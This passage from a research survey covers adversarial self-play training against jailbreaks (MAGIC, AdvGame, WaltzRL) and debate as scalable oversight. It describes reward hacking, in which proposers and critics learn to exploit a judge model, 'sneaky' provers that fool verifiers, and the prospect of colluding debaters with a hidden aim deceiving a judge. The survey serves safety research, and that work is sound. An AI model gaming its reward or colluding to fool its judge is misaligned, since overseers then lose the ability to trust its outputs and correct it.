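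MAGIC gives the attacker and defender separate weights and alternates between them every 15 training steps. The attacker first learns from examples of reworded requests, accompanied by reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two then play almost the same zero-sum game as in Self-RedTeam, with Qwen3Guard as the verifier. For Qwen2.5 7B, attack success on WildGuardTest's disguised requests fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. Qwen3Guard also scored this test, so part of the drop may come from the defender learning the classifier's quirks.

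Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against a frozen attacker. This defender gave harmful answers to 12.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, compared with 19.8% for the full method, so letting the attacker learn did not improve safety on this test. Letting the attacker learn did reduce unnecessary refusals. The full method answered 94.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 81.2% for the defender trained against the frozen attacker.

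*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvGame, which also uses separate weights but drops the zero-sum reward. Under that reward, an attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

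AdvGame also changes the verifier to a judge model that compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Paulus and colleagues consider this more reliable than scoring each answer separately. The table shows how attack success on Qwen2.5 7B changed when they removed parts of the method.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
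| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest weights generate the games, without averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

A learning attacker helped, but the choice of judge mattered more, and weight averaging mattered most. The full method generates its games with a running average of each model's recent weights, which Paulus and colleagues think makes training more stable.

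The method works better on some models than on others. After training, Qwen2.5 7B still answered 94.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, but Llama 3.1 8B answered only 69.9%, down from 98.8%.

### WaltzRL: a second model that helps

WaltzRL makes the game cooperative. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, train one model to answer requests and another to suggest improvements, and users get the benefit of both. A judge model gives an answer 1 if it is neither unsafe nor an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model's main reward is

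improvement = score of the revised answer − score of the first answer

The advising model receives a reward of +1 when its advice turns a bad answer into a good one and −1 for the reverse. Because this reward depends on how the answering model uses the advice, the two models have to adapt to each other.

On Llama 3.1 8B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and unnecessary refusals on a set of difficult harmless requests fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. When reinforcement learning was applied to the answering model alone, the rates were 13.2% and 11.9%. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack now has to fool both models. But no attacker learns during training, and the main tests use fixed sets of requests, so they don't measure how hard it is to find one that fools both.

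### Attacks on the finished models

The other three groups ran automated attack programs against their finished models. These programs adapt their prompts to the model under test, so they are more demanding than a fixed set of prompts. All three groups used a program called PAIR on Qwen2.5 7B and its Self-RedTeam version.

| Tested by | Original model | Self-RedTeam | The group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
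| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | – |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% (MAGIC) |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% (AdvGame) |

Self-RedTeam reduced PAIR's success by 39% in its designers' test, but by only 28% and 17% in two other groups' tests. Differences in judges and settings may explain some of this gap. For example, Liu and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier to judge which attacks succeeded, while Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o. The other two groups were also testing a competitor's method.

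The improvement was smaller against stronger attacks. MAGIC gave harmful answers to 55% of requests from AutoDAN-Turbo, the most successful single-message attack program that Wen and colleagues tried. In multi-turn conversations, with ten attempts per harmful request, at least one attempt succeeded against MAGIC for 85% of requests, compared with 90% for Self-RedTeam and 95% for the original model. AdvGame did well against programs that write readable requests, but a program with access to the model's weights succeeded about 25% of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam.

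In their main experiments, none of the four groups froze its finished defender and trained a new attacker against it. AdvGame's attacker succeeded on only 11% of requests with ten attempts each, but the defender had trained alongside that attacker. Liu and colleagues already have the code for this stricter test. Their attacker-only experiment trains an attacker against a fixed copy of the original model, and they could repeat it with the finished defender. In Go, newly trained adversaries still beat KataGo after it had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence.

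Other defences have done poorly in tests against attackers that adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences and reported attack success rates above 90%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

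## Debate: self-play scored by a judge model

In debate, two copies of a language model argue for different answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this training game in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. The game is zero-sum, with the judge's verdict as the reward, and a model can train on it through self-play.

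The judge can be a person, but training takes thousands of verdicts, so researchers mostly use a model weaker than the debaters. A debate judge may have to rule on a question it could not answer itself, while the classifier that scores Self-RedTeam's game between two copies of a model only has to recognise harmful answers.

### The assumption behind debate

The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. Suppose one debater presents a 20-step proof with a mistake at step 14. A judge that could not have found the mistake may still be able to check step 14 once the opponent points to it. The debater then has to defend that step with further claims, and the opponent can attack the weakest. If the dispute always narrows to something the judge can check, honest answers win, and training a model to win also trains it to be honest.

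The minimax guarantee applies to debate, but it covers the judge's verdicts, not the truth. If some false argument persuades the judge no matter how the opponent replies, a perfect debater will use it. Whether debate leads to true answers therefore depends as much on the judge as on the debaters.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Several early experiments with human debaters and judges found no benefit from debate, and the first attempt to train language models as debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first positive result from training debaters.

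The debaters argued over multiple-choice questions about short stories. One defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages of it that they quoted, which a program checked against the text. Each debater made two speeches, and neither saw the other's speech until the next turn.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates. Before fine-tuning, its stated probabilities were overconfident. It also agreed with an advocate who had no opponent 72% of the time, although such advocates argued for the right answer only half the time.

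The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B that had first learned to imitate debates by people and GPT-4. In self-play, each time the debater in training had a turn, the program sampled two speeches, y₁ and y₂, and continued the debate from both. A speech's reward, r, was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end of the debates that followed. Training then used a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. It compares two probabilities:

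P = σ(γ · r(y₁) − γ · r(y₂))

P_θ = σ(β · [log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π_θ(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x))])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), x is the debate so far, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is the model before this training. P describes how strongly the model should prefer the first speech, and P_θ how strongly it does. The loss is their cross-entropy,

L = −P · log P_θ − (1 − P) · log(1 − P_θ)

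which is smallest when P_θ equals P. A small extra term raises the probability of the better speech directly.

Suppose the judge's average confidence is 0.8 after one speech and 0.6 after the other. With the researchers' value of γ = 7, P = σ(7 × 0.2) = σ(1.4), or about 80%. With β = 0.5, P_θ reaches 80% once training has multiplied the ratio of the better speech's probability to the other's by about 16. If the confidences were 0.61 and 0.60, P would be only 52%, so training would barely change the model. The standard method would treat both pairs alike because it records only which speech was better.

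Training raised the debaters' win rate against an average version of themselves from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the judge did not see the correct answers and the reward did not use them.

For comparison, the researchers trained "consultants", models that argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. Training raised the share of cases in which the judge chose their assigned answer from 36% to 50%, but did not make the judge more accurate. The next table shows the judge's accuracy averaged over all stages of training.

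| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who is right half the time | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, scored separately | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate kept most of its advantage over a single consultant when the two sides never saw each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side, which leave no chance to reply, were also as accurate as those with two. The judge seems to have benefited from seeing evidence for both sides, and there is little sign of the refutation that the original proposal relies on.

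Having an opponent improved what the models learned. After training, debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The correlation between debaters' win rates with the trained judge and with GPT-4o, which had not taken part in training, was 0.98. For consultants it was 0.51, apparently because they had learned what persuaded one particular judge.

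People still wrote the questions, the correct answers and the tempting wrong ones, as well as many of the debates that the models first imitated. The judge learned from people's verdicts. Because one of the two answers was always correct, the judge never faced a debate in which both sides were wrong, which could easily happen with an open research question.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

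A debater can easily help a judge who can't see the story by quoting from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed this advantage in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* by showing the judge the whole problem. A proposer wrote a solution, a copy of the same model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and checked the verdicts against tests or known answers. They did not train any of the models.

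The metric is macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. The table shows how many points debate added over a proposer that defended its solution without a critic.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler judge prompt) |
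| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. With gpt-oss, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 16–31% with one.

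With only five pairings, other explanations also fit. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post rewritten in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say instead that debate helps when the judge's capability is above a threshold. The judge's ability to solve the task unaided cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of its puzzles and still benefited from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its programming problems and did not.

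Debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to approve wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, the rate of these approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges wrongly rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This helps training, where approving a wrong solution reinforces it. Further rebuttals after the first critique did not change the judges' scores.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

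A judge that labels ordinary solutions well may label a model's solutions much less accurately once that model is trained on its verdicts. The model can learn to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic prevents this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model's verdicts supply the reward.

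The Google DeepMind team trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash both to propose solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise them. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with frozen weights, read each solution and critique and gave eight independent verdicts. If six verdicts accepted the solution, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run.

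| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Accuracy was 72.63% after training with the judge alone, 74.74% with a critic added, and 77.30% after training with the correct answers. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap, a modest gain of about two percentage points. It made a larger difference later in training. With the judge alone, the proposer's accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

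Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP the number of incorrect solutions it accepts, TN the number of incorrect solutions it rejects, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and averages 0 for random verdicts. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of them and 5 of the 25 incorrect ones, giving an MCC of 0.73. If the proposer then learns to get the judge to accept 74 correct and 20 incorrect solutions, the MCC falls to 0.34, although 79% of the verdicts are still right.

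With the judge alone, this score fell steadily. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions exploited the judge in the same way, and by 60% almost all did. With a critic, the score remained stable for much longer, and the proposer did not develop that exploit.

It is uncertain how much the critic contributed. Debate training used a learning rate four times lower than the judge-only runs, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training could itself delay reward hacking, which may explain some of the extra durability. The comparison also rests on three judge-only runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

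### Critics exploit the judge too

Debate moved some of the exploitation of the judge from the proposer to the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit on critiques, the critic learned to win on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect trained debaters to exploit the judge unless developers impose restrictions of this kind.

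In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in the runs without limits. They still accept some dishonesty from the critic, because only the proposer's first answer is used after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They are more worried that much of the critic's effort went into superficial persuasion instead of searching for errors.

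A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a different outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells's team trained Qwen3-30B debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The critic increasingly exploited the judge during training, yet the proposer's accuracy rose.

We can reconcile these results by comparing the proposer's average reward for correct and incorrect solutions. If the judge accepts correct solutions at rate a and incorrect ones at rate b, the difference is a − b. The table shows three invented cases in which 80% of solutions are correct.

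| Critic | Correct solutions accepted (a) | Incorrect solutions accepted (b) | Judge's accuracy | Gain from being right (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 80% | 30 points |
| Exploits the judge | 50% | 10% | 58% | 40 points |
| Wins nearly always | 1% | 0% | 21% | 1 point |

In the second case, the critic makes the judge much less accurate but gives the proposer a stronger incentive to be right. This may have happened in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. In the third, almost every solution earns the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from, which fits the collapse in Google DeepMind's runs without word limits. Exploitation by a critic therefore matters most when it removes the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions.

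Weakening the judge further made it easier to exploit. Kenton and colleagues switched off its reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Judge-only training then failed quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it more. With this reply, the proposer nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and one critique. Such rebuttals had made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, which did not train the debaters.

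The proposer also learned the judge's weaknesses easily from a few examples. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the proposer's accuracy on new problems fell, but its ability to convince the judge carried over comparatively well. They suggest that a flaw in the judge may be the same for every problem, whereas mathematical skill is specific to the problem.

### Does the critic need to learn?

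Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. But they also cite a study by Gould and colleagues (2026) in which critiques improved the proposer's accuracy, while optimising the critic as well added little. That study imitated training by generating many answers and keeping the best ones. This method cannot produce strategies that the original model would almost never try, so it may understate what a learning critic contributes.

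Another experiment suggests that the critic could have performed better. The researchers used correct answers to train a critic on solutions from a frozen proposer. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions well when rewarded for its own correct verdicts, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too hard to change.

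To check for the cycles that affect plain self-play, the researchers paired proposers and critics from checkpoints 5% of the training run apart. Both roles improved early on and then levelled off without obvious cycling. This comparison covers only neighbouring versions, so it could miss a longer cycle. Kenton and colleagues also do not report testing the finished proposer against a newly trained critic.

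They did run a milder stress test, instructing the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win. Two models that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge.

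### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three speeches of up to 100 words each. The researchers did not train the debaters. Across all the experiments, 507 human participants chose a statement before and after reading the arguments.

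| Judge | What the judge read | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points (p = 0.028). But their starting accuracy was low because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. The percentages are consistent with 92 participants. With a group of that size, the final accuracy of 57.6% is only about one and a half standard errors above guessing and is not clearly higher than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

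The contrast in the title is also less sharp than it seems. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and all the commercial models were more accurate than people both before and after the debate. They probably had little room to improve because they knew many of the facts from their training data. Models prompted to hold a false belief had room to improve, but most stayed wrong. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which corrected itself most, rose only from 3.5% to 20.2% accuracy. The researchers told these models both to answer from the false point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, and this conflict may partly explain why most stayed wrong.

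These studies suggest that debate helps when it gives the judge information it lacks and can use, such as a quotation from a hidden story or an error it can check. A judge that already knows the answer gains little, and one too weak to check the arguments may do worse, as Gemma did. Even a judge that gains little on ordinary questions may need a critic during training, because the proposer keeps searching for the judge's mistakes. In Google DeepMind's experiment, much of the critic's benefit came from stopping the judge from getting worse. Inference tests such as Carro's therefore cannot show whether debate works as a training method.

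### Using several judges

A panel of judges may be harder to fool than a single judge, since an argument that fools one may not fool the others. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

But judge models often make the same mistakes, as the repeated answers in R-Zero's votes did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation between judges' errors at 0.94 to 0.97 for panels that used a single Qwen3 model for every judge, and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels that used a single MiniMax model. Under the paper's statistical model, three judges that are each 80% accurate would together be only about 80.5% accurate at a correlation of 0.7, and would barely improve on 80% at 0.95. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors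 were independent.

*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Having the judges debate one another lowered accuracy.

Panels worked better for people than for AI judges. When Carro and colleagues combined participants' votes and gave confident participants more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No voting method significantly improved the AI panels, and seven judges were no better than three. A panel of seven varied AI judges was 61.3% accurate before reading the debate, 58.3% after reading it, and 64.3% after the judges discussed their answers, a net gain of only 3 points. In panels built from copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

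None of these tests trained debaters to persuade a panel. Debaters trained that way would learn arguments that fool most of the judges at once, so the judges' shared errors would matter even more than they do on ordinary questions.

Changing what a single judge sees has not reliably fixed the problem either. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge choose between two solutions instead of scoring one, the proposer exploited the judge faster. In AdvGame, by contrast, comparing two answers made the safety judge more reliable. Comparing two solutions to a mathematics problem doesn't help the judge find an error in either, and the judge can still choose the one that looks better.

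### Changing the rules of debate

Debate can also fail when a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible parts that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but cannot find where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a protocol in which a prover splits a claim into smaller ones and an estimator assigns each a probability, so the estimator can express doubt without locating the exact flaw. They prove that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win without needing far more computation than its opponent.

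In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete test of this protocol with reinforcement learning. They used questions about long texts and could verify the answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the incentives still did not work as intended.

### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) train the judge along with the models it scores. The judge, a small model called the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier trains on solutions from both provers, so it can learn to reject those that fooled the previous one. The sneaky prover plays much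 the same role as AlphaStar's exploiters, but it targets the judge.

Elasky and colleagues point out that this method aims to make reasoning easy to check, whereas debate aims to establish whether the conclusion is true. The method also requires correct answers throughout training, both to teach the verifier and to tell the two provers' solutions apart. Google DeepMind's debate experiment kept its judge frozen and needed no correct answers for training, but the judge could not learn from arguments that fooled it. A developer might train a verifier on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them, but that would work only if the tricks it had learned to reject in mathematics resembled those that models discover elsewhere.
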